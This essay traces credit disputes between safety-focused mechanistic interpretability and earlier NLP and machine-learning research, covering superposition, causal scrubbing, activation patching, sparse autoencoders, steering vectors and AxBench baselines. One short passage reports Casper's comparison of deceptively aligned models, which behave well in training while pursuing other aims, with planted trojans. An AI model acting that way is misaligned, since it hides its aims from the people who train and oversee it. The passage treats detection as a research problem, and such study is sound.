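Stephen Casper, the critic who equated superposition with an older idea, was then a doctoral student at MIT and an AI safety researcher. In February 2023 he published *Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, the fifth of 12 posts in a series on making interpretability useful to engineers. He wrote that the safety community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed several paradigms" from elsewhere.

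Casper knew the interpretability research outside the safety community well, because he had just co-written a survey of ways to interpret neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections on methods was about circuits, and only four relied heavily on work from the safety community. He had heard people in that community refer a little dismissively to everyone else's work as "traditional interpretability", and advise newcomers to start projects rather than read. But he also thanked Chris Olah and Neel Nanda for discussing the subject with him, and praised several of the methods he criticised.

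His three verbs differ in seriousness. Renaming an idea may only confuse people, but reinventing it means somebody did the work twice. The post moves between the three verbs, and much of the argument in the comments was about which one applied.

### Entanglement

In an entangled representation, each unit responds to a mixture of the factors that disentanglement researchers try to separate. Casper traced this use of the word in deep learning to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, and noted that by 2022 there was enough research on it for a survey. He argued that polysemanticity and superposition were the same thing as entanglement, and equated them in a heading with an equals sign.

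A small example shows how far the equals sign holds. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and represents two features:

h₁ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂

h₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

Each neuron responds to both features, so the representation is entangled and both neurons are polysemantic. But the layer has no more features than dimensions, so this is not superposition as the circuits papers define it. The layer only rotates the axes, so it loses no information, and rotating them back separates the features. For example, a later layer can recover x₁ exactly by computing 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂, whatever the value of x₂.

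Now suppose that the same two neurons represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

h₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

h₂ = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

If all three features have the value 1, both neurons output zero, just as they do when no feature is present, and no rotation can distinguish the two cases. As in the toy models, the code works only if features rarely occur together.

A representation can be entangled without superposition, but superposition always involves entanglement. If there are more features than neurons and every feature affects at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. Superposition is therefore a special case of entanglement in which the mixing is unavoidable and the network relies on sparsity to handle it.

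The two cases also need different remedies. The first needs a better pair of axes, which can be surprisingly hard to find. If the two features follow independent bell curves of equal width, the points (h₁, h₂) form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so nothing in the data shows which axes are right. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and co-authors, whom Casper quoted on the aims of the field, proved more generally that, without further assumptions, no method can disentangle factors from unlabelled data alone. Sparsity is one such assumption. If usually only one feature is present at a time, most points lie along a few lines, one for each feature. The first example has two lines and the second has three, so a method that looks for a better pair of axes cannot give the third feature in the second example its own axis.

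Casper was right that polysemantic neurons are the same thing as entangled units, but he was wrong to extend this to superposition, because superposition includes a claim about the number of features and entanglement does not. He also named Arora's work on word senses and Simon Thorpe's 1989 paper on neural codes as precedents. Arora's work is a much stronger precedent for superposition than Thorpe's paper.

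Casper thought Olah's team had been aware of the entanglement literature in 2017 and 2020 but had not engaged with it thoroughly. He accepted that most of that literature studies autoencoders, networks that compress data and then restore it, but saw no reason why this should matter, since a classifier can also take a compressed representation as input. The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) is itself a small autoencoder, which narrowed the difference further. Casper acknowledged that this paper's discussion of related work was "much more thorough", so his complaint about missing references applied mainly to the 2017 and 2020 papers.

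One commenter replied that research groups often study the same idea under different names, which can help because each group brings its own perspective. The commenter added that anyone can find a precedent for a paper in hindsight. They asked whether Casper could produce an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as Anthropic's and reported similar experiments, and he did not produce one.

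Casper, who posts as scasper, replied that his complaint went beyond citations. He said the 2017 and 2020 articles had started "a line of research that is causing confusion and redundant work", and that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally. He also believed that disentanglement researchers had produced valuable methods for building more interpretable networks, while the safety community had not.

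The commenter then distinguished between groups that work on a topic in parallel using different words, which is normal, and a group so isolated that it wastes effort, which is bad. Casper had treated the two as one. To show the second, the commenter said, a critic needs a specific case where somebody claimed an already published result as new. That is a reasonable standard for a charge about findings, and Casper did not meet it. To support his charge about methods, he needed to show that a disentanglement method does better than the circuits researchers' own methods on their own problem. He referred readers to a page of his survey instead of making the comparison.

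### Two methods and their relatives

Casper was more specific about *Softmax Linear Units*, the 2022 Anthropic paper in which Elhage and co-authors tried to design polysemantic neurons away. An ordinary activation function handles each neuron separately. Theirs makes the neurons in a layer compete:

output of neuron *i* = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

If two neurons have inputs of 4 and 1, their outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05. If both have an input of 4, each output is 2. Spreading one feature over many neurons therefore reduces each neuron's output.

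Neuroscientists call this kind of competition lateral inhibition, because active nerve cells suppress their neighbours. Casper wrote that using it to reduce entanglement was "nothing new", and that the paper made the technique look more original than it was by hardly discussing earlier work of this kind. He added as a "fun fact" that AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom, also had a form of lateral inhibition.

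AlexNet is a weak precedent. It divides each activation by a number that grows with the activations of its neighbours. If our two neurons are neighbours and no others are active, it divides both by the same number, so the ratio between them stays at 4 to 1. Anthropic's function raises the ratio to about 80 to 1, which should discourage mixed neurons. AlexNet's designers were also aiming for accuracy rather than neurons that people could understand. The general principle was old, and the paper should have discussed it, but Elhage and co-authors added a test in transformer language models. In blinded experiments, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with smaller gains in the largest models.

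The other method was contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and co-authors introduced in 2022 to find out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one version answered "yes" and another answered "no". They recorded the model's activations for both, adjusted them so that the words "yes" and "no" would not give the game away, and trained a simple classifier to turn each set of activations into a probability of being true. The training minimises

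(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the classifier from settling on 0.5 for both. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01; with 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25.

Casper made two objections to the name, which he called nitpicks. He thought "contrastive probing" would have been clearer, because the classifier is a probe. He also preferred "self-supervised" to the paper's "unsupervised", because the researchers supply pairs that they know contain one true and one false statement, even though they don't label which is which. The loss doesn't provide that information either, since it is the same for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 as for 0.9 and 0.1.

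Casper's complaint about the missing literature matters more. Burns and co-authors called their classifier a probe, but according to Casper they did not engage with research on probing, where others had already trained probes without ordinary labels. NLP researchers had learned by then that a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, and contrast-consistent search has this fault. For example, a probe could ignore truth and detect whether the question mentions an animal. If it gives the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0 for questions that do, and the reverse for all others, its loss is zero. Later in 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors at Google DeepMind proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions allows zero loss in this way.

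Burns and co-authors had also checked their probe's answers against the correct ones, so their accuracy figures do not depend on the loss alone. But the method's main attraction for safety was that it could be used where nobody knows the correct answers, and there no such check is possible. In this case, unfamiliarity with a neighbouring literature plausibly did practical harm, which is the best support in the post for Casper's view that isolation does more harm than a gap in a reference list.

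### Circuits as programs

Casper's longest argument was about program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description or examples of their behavior. He divided circuit analysis into coming up with a hypothesis about the algorithm inside a network and testing whether it is correct. He thought the second step might be manageable but the first was very hard. Forming a hypothesis from a network's inputs and outputs resembles program synthesis, he argued, while forming one from its weights resembles translating between programming languages. Textbooks explained why both problems were difficult, and in early 2023 software could still translate only partly between Python and Java, two languages that people can read.

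Casper concluded that success with small circuits is little evidence of success with large ones. He reasoned that a program for a simple task is easy to find in a network because a person can easily write one, but nobody needs a neural network for such tasks. To get further, researchers would have to generate hypotheses automatically. Others had already begun doing this by extracting decision trees from networks or distilling networks into programs in specialised languages. He thought some of this work was "outpacing" the safety community on the safety community's own goals, although he admitted that it had not scaled to many practical problems either.

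The work does resemble program synthesis, but less closely than he suggested. Given the example A B A B A, followed by B, a synthesis program might return the rule "find the last earlier copy of the current token and repeat what followed it" or the rule "repeat the token before the current one". Both fit the example, so either counts as a solution, but a circuits researcher has to find out which one the network follows. More examples can help. For A B C D A, the first rule gives B and the second gives D. But two programs can agree on every input and still work differently inside, and then researchers can only tell which one the network uses by examining its weights or experimenting on its activations. Translation is a closer analogy because a translator starts from the actual program.

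One commenter described the connection Casper drew between circuits research and program synthesis as "possible but far from obvious". The commenter wrote that advising circuits researchers to pay attention to program synthesis might be sensible, but that describing their work as reinventing, reframing or renaming it was "far too strong". The commenter also pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones. Casper found it plausible but "a little hand-wavy" that basic insights would prove useful in unpredictable ways. He said that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, which he had not seen in six years of circuits research.

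The objection to the word "reinventing" is correct, and Casper's own text supports it. He wrote that he knew of no one in the safety community who had noticed the link with program synthesis, and he complained that the community's researchers were doing by hand what others had begun to automate. Since they had not built an automatic method, they could not have reinvented one. He was accusing them of neglecting useful tools, which may well be a fair criticism but is not about priority.

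Another commenter asked why Casper had not mentioned the usual comparison between interpretability and reverse-engineering a compiled program, since Olah and Nanda had both written about it and Nanda had consulted an expert. Casper replied that they had drawn an analogy without getting any methods from it. The commenter thought it was too early to tell, because the articles were only a year old and the field was small. On the podcast AXRP (2023) that May, Casper said he wanted a mix of basic science and engineering, with many more people working on engineering applications if powerful AI might arrive soon.

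Casper made a similar comparison between deceptive alignment and trojans. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. A trojan is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue and usually planted by tampering with the training data. Casper argued that detecting and removing one is almost the same technical problem as detecting and removing the other. This was hardly an accusation, since he added that many safety researchers already understood the similarity and were doing excellent work on trojans. A commenter called the comparison "a big stretch", arguing that deception depends on how a model reasons and not only on whether a cue makes it behave very differently.

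### Whether reinvention is bad

One reader voted against the post because it assumed that reinvention is wasteful. This reader argued that people don't see all the consequences of what they know or learn from everything they read, so a new way of putting an old idea can make some conclusions easier to reach. Working something out again can also teach a general procedure, whereas reading about it may only provide the result.

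Casper had "no arguments with the existence of productive reframing", but answered that reframing could obviously be harmful too, and that the general argument did not make him glad about the particular cases in his post. On superposition, he repeated that the new vocabulary had caused confusion and insularity.

Superposition is a better example for his opponent than for him. Researchers were able to work out when a network will mix features and when it won't once they asked how many features a layer could hold, instead of only how to separate mixed units. That reframing was productive, but it would have been just as productive if the first article had included a paragraph on Bengio and Arora. The value of looking at an old idea afresh doesn't justify leaving out where the idea came from.

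### Causal scrubbing

Casper had not raised the best-documented omission in the discussion. He had praised causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research had published on the Alignment Forum in 2022, as an exciting way to test hypotheses about circuits. But he cautioned that such a test can only be as good as the hypotheses people give it, and that some people were forming theirs by removing parts of a network until only the essential ones were left. He considered this a form of network compression. Ramanujan and co-authors had shown in 2020 that a network with random weights can be made to perform a task just by deleting the unhelpful weights, so a part that performs the task in isolation need not be the part that performs it in the full network.

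In the comments, a reader asked whether causal scrubbing itself duplicated the work of Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, and quoted a Stanford AI Lab article about their theory of causal abstraction, which deals with when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes what a network does. Geiger's team used an early version in 2020 to explain how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences contain negation. In 2021 and 2022 they developed the theory, building on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, and applied it to harder sentences and to computer vision.

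Both methods replace activations. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one activation, *a*, stores the sum of the first two. Geiger's team would run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace *a* with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is correct, the network should add 9 and 3 and answer 12. They call this an interchange intervention. Causal scrubbing replaces *a* with its value from an input that should make no difference under the hypothesis, such as (0, 3, 8), where the first two numbers also add up to 3. The answer should stay at 6.

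The first test compares the network with the proposed algorithm, and the second compares the network with itself, so they can give different results. Suppose *a* does nothing and the network stores the sum somewhere else. The interchange intervention exposes the mistake because the answer is 6 instead of 12. The replacement from (0, 3, 8) misses it because the answer stays at 6, as predicted. Causal scrubbing still catches the mistake because it also replaces the parts of the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. One of those parts holds the real sum, so the answers go wrong. Causal scrubbing also treats an activation that feeds several later parts of the network as several copies and can replace each copy separately, which causal abstraction does not do.

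In reply to the reader's question, one of the Redwood researchers said the team had been "quite familiar" with Geiger's work before writing their post and thought it "importantly different", but "it seems like we forgot to cite it". The researcher hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper.

In this reply, the author confirms that the later researchers knew of the earlier work and had not said so, which readers usually have to guess. An author who volunteers this in public, in reply to a polite question, was probably not trying to hide it. Forgetting to mention earlier work is believable in a long forum post that no editor or referee had checked, though refereeing exists to catch such mistakes.

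The claim that the methods are importantly different is true of their procedures but less true of their purpose. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues begin by asking how well an interpretation explains what a model does, and write that "there hasn't been much work on this question" despite recent progress in MI. Geiger's team had been working on that question for two years. The statement is easier to defend if MI means a particular community, to which Geiger did not belong, than if it means the study of mechanisms inside networks.

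Another discussion of causal scrubbing also raised its similarity to the Stanford work. The reply was that the algorithms were quite different but obviously addressed a related problem. One participant suspected that the differences might not greatly affect which hypotheses pass, although the methods did disagree in some examples. A later edit linked to a post comparing the two approaches in much more detail. Such a comparison is more useful than the missing citation would have been, because it helps researchers choose between the methods.

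Geiger's theory has since become more central to the field. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it in *Causal Abstraction* as "a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability". They submitted the paper in January 2023, a month before Casper's post. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Geiger and others have also argued for a stricter definition of MI, under which an explanation must follow the whole causal path from a model's input to its output. Most early MI work would not qualify. Even induction heads would be only part of an explanation, because a full one would also have to show how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

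### The credit for activation patching

The same 2020 work by Geiger's team also went uncredited for activation patching. In his 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to the ROME paper by Kevin Meng and co-authors. Saphra and Wiegreffe point in a footnote to two earlier papers, one by Jesse Vig and co-authors and one by Geiger's team.

Meng and co-authors wanted to find where a language model stores facts. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the representation of the name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored one activation at a time from the undisturbed run and measured which ones brought the answer back. Vig and co-authors had earlier copied activations between runs to find the neurons and attention heads responsible for gender bias, for example in sentences about nurses. The tasks differ, but the basic experiment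 is the same, so the method is clearly older than Meng's paper. Meng and co-authors cited Vig's paper for this kind of causal analysis, so Nanda could have found the earlier source in the paper he credited.

Nanda's guide was also inconsistent in classing activation patching as MI but ROME as something else, since ROME relies on activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as a sign that the boundary of MI was no longer technical, and Nanda wrote that MI "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. However, the classification counts against the suspicion that he wanted to claim the technique for his own community, because he credited it to a paper he placed outside that community.

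## The complaints of NLP researchers, 2023–2024

Casper argued his case in a long post and defended it in the comments. NLP researchers mostly complained in a sentence or two on Twitter, so their accusations are harder to check. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote fragments of these tweets in their history and quote them more fully in the reference list, but they don't say which papers the tweets were about.

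The full comments are sometimes milder than the quoted fragments. According to the history, Yoav Artzi of Cornell said that some MI work was "not new". He actually wrote that an ability of language models was *likely* not new, and that current models probably did it much better. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". He said "we" rather than singling out the MI community, and "again" suggests that he had seen it happen before.

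### Which papers the posts were about

Only Belinkov's target is certain, because he described the subject of *Representation Engineering* and tagged two of its authors. The paper was missing important references when he complained. The related-work section in the first version, which Zou and colleagues published in October 2023, omits his survey of probing and almost all the NLP research on probing before 2023, including the papers by Giulianelli and Elazar. It does cite Shauli Ravfogel's work on erasing concepts from a model's activations and some recent classifiers that detect true statements. The March 2025 revision adds some of the missing references, including Belinkov's survey.

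Ravfogel, an NLP researcher then at Bar-Ilan University, complained in 2023 that a post involving an autoencoder ignored much of the earlier work. He wrote that many of its claims, apart from the autoencoder, "were published in the past". Two well-known works on sparse autoencoders came out that autumn, and he could have meant either. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website, and a team led by Hoagy Cunningham wrote about its results on LessWrong as well as in a paper. Since Ravfogel set the autoencoder aside, he presumably had other findings in mind, such as that models represent concepts as directions. NLP researchers had published evidence of that, but we can't check what the post failed to acknowledge without knowing which post he meant.

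Artzi mentioned the "florida" example from a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. When they trained word vectors on neighbouring words, the vectors nearest to "florida" belonged mainly to places in Florida, such as Gainesville and Tampa. When they used grammatical relations instead, the nearest were other states, such as Texas and Louisiana. Artzi's post names no paper, but Artzi may have been thinking of *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (October 2023), in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the coordinates of places from a language model's activations. If so, the idea was older than the 2014 paper, because Louwerse and Zwaan had published *Language Encodes Geographical Information* in 2009. Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence about what a large model stores internally would still be new.

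Andreas's joke could apply to any paper that trains a classifier on activations and gives the method a new name. Several such papers appeared in 2023, including *Representation Engineering*, and nothing in his post shows which he meant.

In 2024 Tim Davidson wrote that watching the MI community "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies" was both exciting and concerning. A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a model's activations lie. A circle has a non-trivial topology because, unlike a straight line, it closes on itself. The most likely target is a paper from that May by Joshua Engels and co-authors, which found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Neuroscientists had already found such shapes in brains. In 2022, for example, Richard Gardner and co-authors showed that the activity of grid cells, which help rats keep track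 of their location, lies on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The idea that a neural code can have this kind of shape was therefore familiar, although the finding about language models was a different result.

In another post, from 2023, an anonymous account advised Anthropic to ground its research better in subjects such as compressed sensing and frames. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already discussed compressed sensing at length, so the criticism was fair only about frames.

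None of these posts gives enough detail to settle who had an idea first. But for two of the subjects they raise, sparse dictionaries and steering, the published work can be compared in detail.

### Sparse dictionaries before 2023

A sparse autoencoder, like Arora's method for finding word senses, writes a vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large stock, in the hope that people can understand each direction. A common way to find the directions is to minimise

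‖x − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

averaged over many vectors. Here dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary and aⱼ is how much of it the vector contains. The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second is a charge for every bit of every direction used, which drives most of the aⱼ to zero. A larger λ makes the code sparser and the reconstruction worse.

Manaal Faruqui and co-authors used this objective in their 2015 paper *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, adding a penalty to keep the dictionary's values small. They learned dictionaries of 3,000 directions from 300-dimensional word vectors. About nine in ten coefficients for a typical word were zero.

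Faruqui's team used a test called word intrusion to find out whether people could understand the new dimensions. A person sees a few words that all score high on one dimension, plus an intruder that does not, and tries to pick the intruder. This is easy only if the other words have something obvious in common. People succeeded 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. The team also gave both kinds of vector to ordinary classifiers, for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, and the sparse vectors did slightly better on average.

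Three years later Anant Subramanian and co-authors replaced the optimisation with an autoencoder in *SPINE: SParse Interpretable Neural Embeddings*. Their network expanded each word vector of 300 numbers into 1,000 units, then rebuilt the vector from them. The loss penalised reconstruction error, units that were active too often, and activations that were not close to zero or one. With GloVe vectors, people found the intruder 68% of the time, compared with 28% for Faruqui's method and 23% for the original vectors. The figures for original vectors differ so much between the two studies that results are comparable only within each study.

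SPINE differed from the sparse autoencoders used on language models only in that it was trained on word vectors instead of a model's activations. Ravfogel was therefore generous to exempt the autoencoder from his complaint.

In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun extended sparse dictionaries to the activations of transformers, which, unlike word vectors, depend on the whole context. They collected BERT's activations for words in running text and learned one dictionary for all its layers, using the same two-part objective with nonnegative coefficients. The title of their paper describes the activations as a "linear superposition of transformer factors".

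Yun's team interpreted each direction by reading the passages in which it was most active, which is close to how MI researchers have interpreted features since 2023. Some directions separated the meanings of a word, such as "left" as the opposite of "right" and "left" as the past tense of "leave". Others, mostly active in later layers, responded to patterns across a sentence or a longer passage. The answer to the first two questions in each case is yes for the central idea, that a sparse dictionary can be used to find understandable features in a trained transformer.

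### What the 2023 papers added

Cunningham's team and the Anthropic team, led by Trenton Bricken, kept the objective but calculated the coefficients differently. In classical sparse coding, the computer has to search for the best coefficients for every new vector. A standard sparse autoencoder computes each one in a single step:

aⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Training determines wⱼ and bⱼ along with the dictionary. The single step is much faster, which matters when the data consists of billions of activations, but it cannot always find the best coefficients. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes it as an additional constraint on an ordinary dictionary-learning problem.

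The objective also has a loophole, because doubling the length of a direction and halving its coefficient halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken's team prevented this by giving every direction a length of 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction. Dorrell proved that both versions have the same solutions apart from scale.

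The sizes of the models and dictionaries changed more than the mathematics. Bricken's team studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries with 512 to about 131,000 features, concentrating on one with 4,096. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

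The tests of interpretability were also more demanding. In Bricken's study, a person wrote an explanation of each neuron or feature without knowing which it was, then scored the explanation on a 14-point scale. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. Cunningham's team had one language model write an explanation of each feature and another use it to predict where the feature would be active. Their features scored higher than single neurons, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to grade how well a feature's description fitted the text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match.

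The most important addition was intervention. Yun's team showed what text a direction responded to, but this didn't establish whether the model used that direction. Bricken's team artificially activated individual features and saw the model's text change accordingly. Cunningham's team copied features between runs to find the ones a model used to identify which person a sentence referred to. Templeton's team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to pictures of it, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. They also showed that they could steer the model with such features.

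Cunningham's paper cites Yun's as one of a small number of earlier works that had learned sparse dictionaries for trained models, and Bricken's introduction mentions earlier dictionary learning on network activations, so the charge of concealing predecessors is false for both papers. Critics were right that the method was old, but the findings were partly new. Yun had shown that such features exist in a transformer but not that they affect its output.

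### Steering a model with a vector

Representation engineering has similar precedents. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and co-authors showed that arithmetic on word vectors can solve some analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". Two years later Alec Radford and co-authors applied similar arithmetic to a network that generates pictures of faces. They subtracted the input vector for a neutral woman from the one for a smiling woman, added the vector for a neutral man, and got a picture of a smiling man. This was already a form of steering because the arithmetic changed what the network produced.

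Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters brought the idea to language models in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which appeared at an ACL conference. They began with an odd question, which was whether one can make GPT-2 write a given sentence by adding a single vector to its activations while leaving its weights alone. To find the vector *z*, they maximised

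Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, z)

the total log-probability of the sentence's words. It worked almost perfectly for sentences from several kinds of text.

They then averaged the vectors for positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector for a negative review. Given the new vector, GPT-2 produced a more positive version of the review. The results were comparable to those of systems designed specifically for this task.

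Activation addition, which Alexander Turner and co-authors introduced in 2023, does without the search. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations h₊ and h₋ at one layer. While the model writes, it changes the activations at that layer:

h ← h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where *c* sets the strength. Turner's team showed that this works in a larger version of GPT-2 and needs no training at all. Their abstract explains that earlier researchers had learned their steering vectors, so they gave credit for the idea and stated accurately what they had changed.

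Zou's team was less careful. The related-work section in the first version of *Representation Engineering* cites five pieces by Turner and co-authors, four of them blog posts. It does not cite Subramani's paper, although anyone who looked up the fifth piece would have come across it. The section does mention arithmetic on word vectors and images. In 2025, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, still introduced the subject as "a novel paradigm", which suggests that the new name had succeeded in making the subject seem new.

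Zou's team uses a method called linear artificial tomography to find a direction for a concept. The researcher writes prompts meant to bring out the concept, for example by asking the language model how much honesty a passage contains, or by telling it to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in another. The researcher then records the model's activations and fits a linear model to them. The default is principal component analysis, which needs no labels and finds the direction along which the differences between pairs of activations vary most.

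Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubted in early 2024 that the method Zou's team used to read concepts improved on an ordinary linear classifier (a probe). In *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, he called training a linear classifier "an extremely well known technique". As far as he could tell, a classifier did just as well in the one experiment where Zou's team had compared the two. He added that a single experiment was not much evidence and that a classifier might need more examples.

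Zou accepted that probes belong to what his paper calls representation reading, but thought it was too simple to equate his method with ordinary probing. He said that his method often uses no labels, and that its success depends on carefully designed prompts and on reading the activations in the right place. He also said that ordinary probes often fail on new kinds of data and are ineffective for controlling a model. This is the fullest reply by any author involved, although he was answering criticism like Belinkov's rather than Belinkov himself.

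A small example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the activations in each pair differ by 1 along a direction for honesty and by amounts spread evenly from −3 to 3 along a direction for length. The average squared difference is 1 for honesty and 3 for length, so principal component analysis picks length. Researchers who know which prompt in each pair was the honest one can take the average difference instead, which cancels the differences in length and leaves only honesty. As Zou's reply implies, they can also avoid the problem by keeping the length the same within each pair. But without labels, they can't tell from the analysis when the prompts have failed, a weakness shared by contrast-consistent search.

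### The comparison with simple baselines

Belinkov's complaint had mentioned improved baselines. In January 2025, a Stanford team that included Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts published *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares many methods on the same concepts. It uses two of Google's Gemma models and up to 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released.

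One half of the benchmark tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The other half tests steering. A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

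| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, the Stanford team's own method | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest such methods, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat sparse autoencoders and the method of Zou's team at both detection and steering. Greenblatt was right about the probe on detection, where it beat Zou's method by a wide margin. Zou was right that probes are poor at steering a model, but his own method was hardly better, and prompting the model worked far better than either.

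Both losing methods were tested at a disadvantage. The benchmark used Zou's method without the specially designed prompts that he considered essential, so it tested the general procedure rather than the best version of it. For the sparse autoencoders, the team chose the feature whose published description matched the concept, and these descriptions can be wrong. When the team used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, so most of the detection failure came from poor descriptions. Steering did not improve, so its failure had a different cause.

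A second comparison came from researchers within MI. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels, Neel Nanda and co-authors trained classifiers on 113 labelled text datasets, some using a sparse autoencoder's features and others using the model's raw activations. They chose conditions in which clean features should help: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The sparse features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve on the standard methods alone.

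Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion that spring. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post on the two approaches, reports that the company deprioritized sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

### Whether the neglect had a cost

These results suggest that it did, though the harm is hard to measure. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe "a flurry" of follow-up work on sparse autoencoders after *Towards Monosemanticity* and list 11 examples from 2024 alone. Templeton and colleagues describe scaling up the method as a major priority of Anthropic's team, and acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether the features captured what the model computes. Well over a year passed after *Towards Monosemanticity* before anyone published broad comparisons of sparse autoencoders with a probe or a difference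 in means, neither of which was new or took much compute.

NLP researchers would probably have asked for such comparisons earlier, because they had argued at length since 2018 about what a probe's accuracy means without a proper baseline. Kantamneni's experiment also resembles one from 2015, in which Faruqui's team trained classifiers on sparse and original word vectors to see which did better. If MI researchers had repeated that experiment on a language model in 2023, they would have learned early on that a feature can be easy to interpret without being useful for classification.

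However, reading Faruqui would not necessarily have made them more cautious. The useful lesson was in the design of the experiment, but the sparse vectors outperformed the dense ones in 2015, and that result might well have encouraged people to expect the same from sparse autoencoders.

There is also a good argument that the comparisons with baselines measure the wrong thing. To train a probe for deception, somebody has to think of deception and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without anyone specifying them in advance, and some may be surprising. AxBench and Kantamneni's study start with known concepts, so neither measures this advantage. Their results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders for monitoring and steering, which Anthropic and others had also hoped to do, but much weaker evidence against using them for exploration.

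Overlooking Subramani's paper probably did little harm to the work on steering. Turner's team knew of it and had found a method that needed less computation, and Zou's team built on that method. Overlooking the research on probes did more harm. As a result, Zou's team presented their method as an improved baseline for reading concepts after, by Greenblatt's reading, comparing it with an ordinary probe only once. The Stanford team later found that the probe scored more than 0.2 higher.

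### Results since the comparisons

Some later work reports better results for sparse autoencoders. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Belinkov showed in 2025 that a feature can respond to a concept in the input without having much effect on the output. Choosing features by their descriptions, as the Stanford team had done, often selects such features. When Arad's team discarded them, steering improved two to three times and became competitive with methods that need labelled data. Tripling the sparse autoencoders' AxBench score would bring it to about 0.5, close to ReFT-r1 but well below prompting.

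Other work uses older mathematics to explain what sparse autoencoders do. Bricken's team had noticed that features split as the dictionary grows. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate features for the letters and the digits in base64 text. Dorrell argues that the autoencoder's training objective causes this splitting. If so, the splitting doesn't show that the model lacks a general concept of base64.

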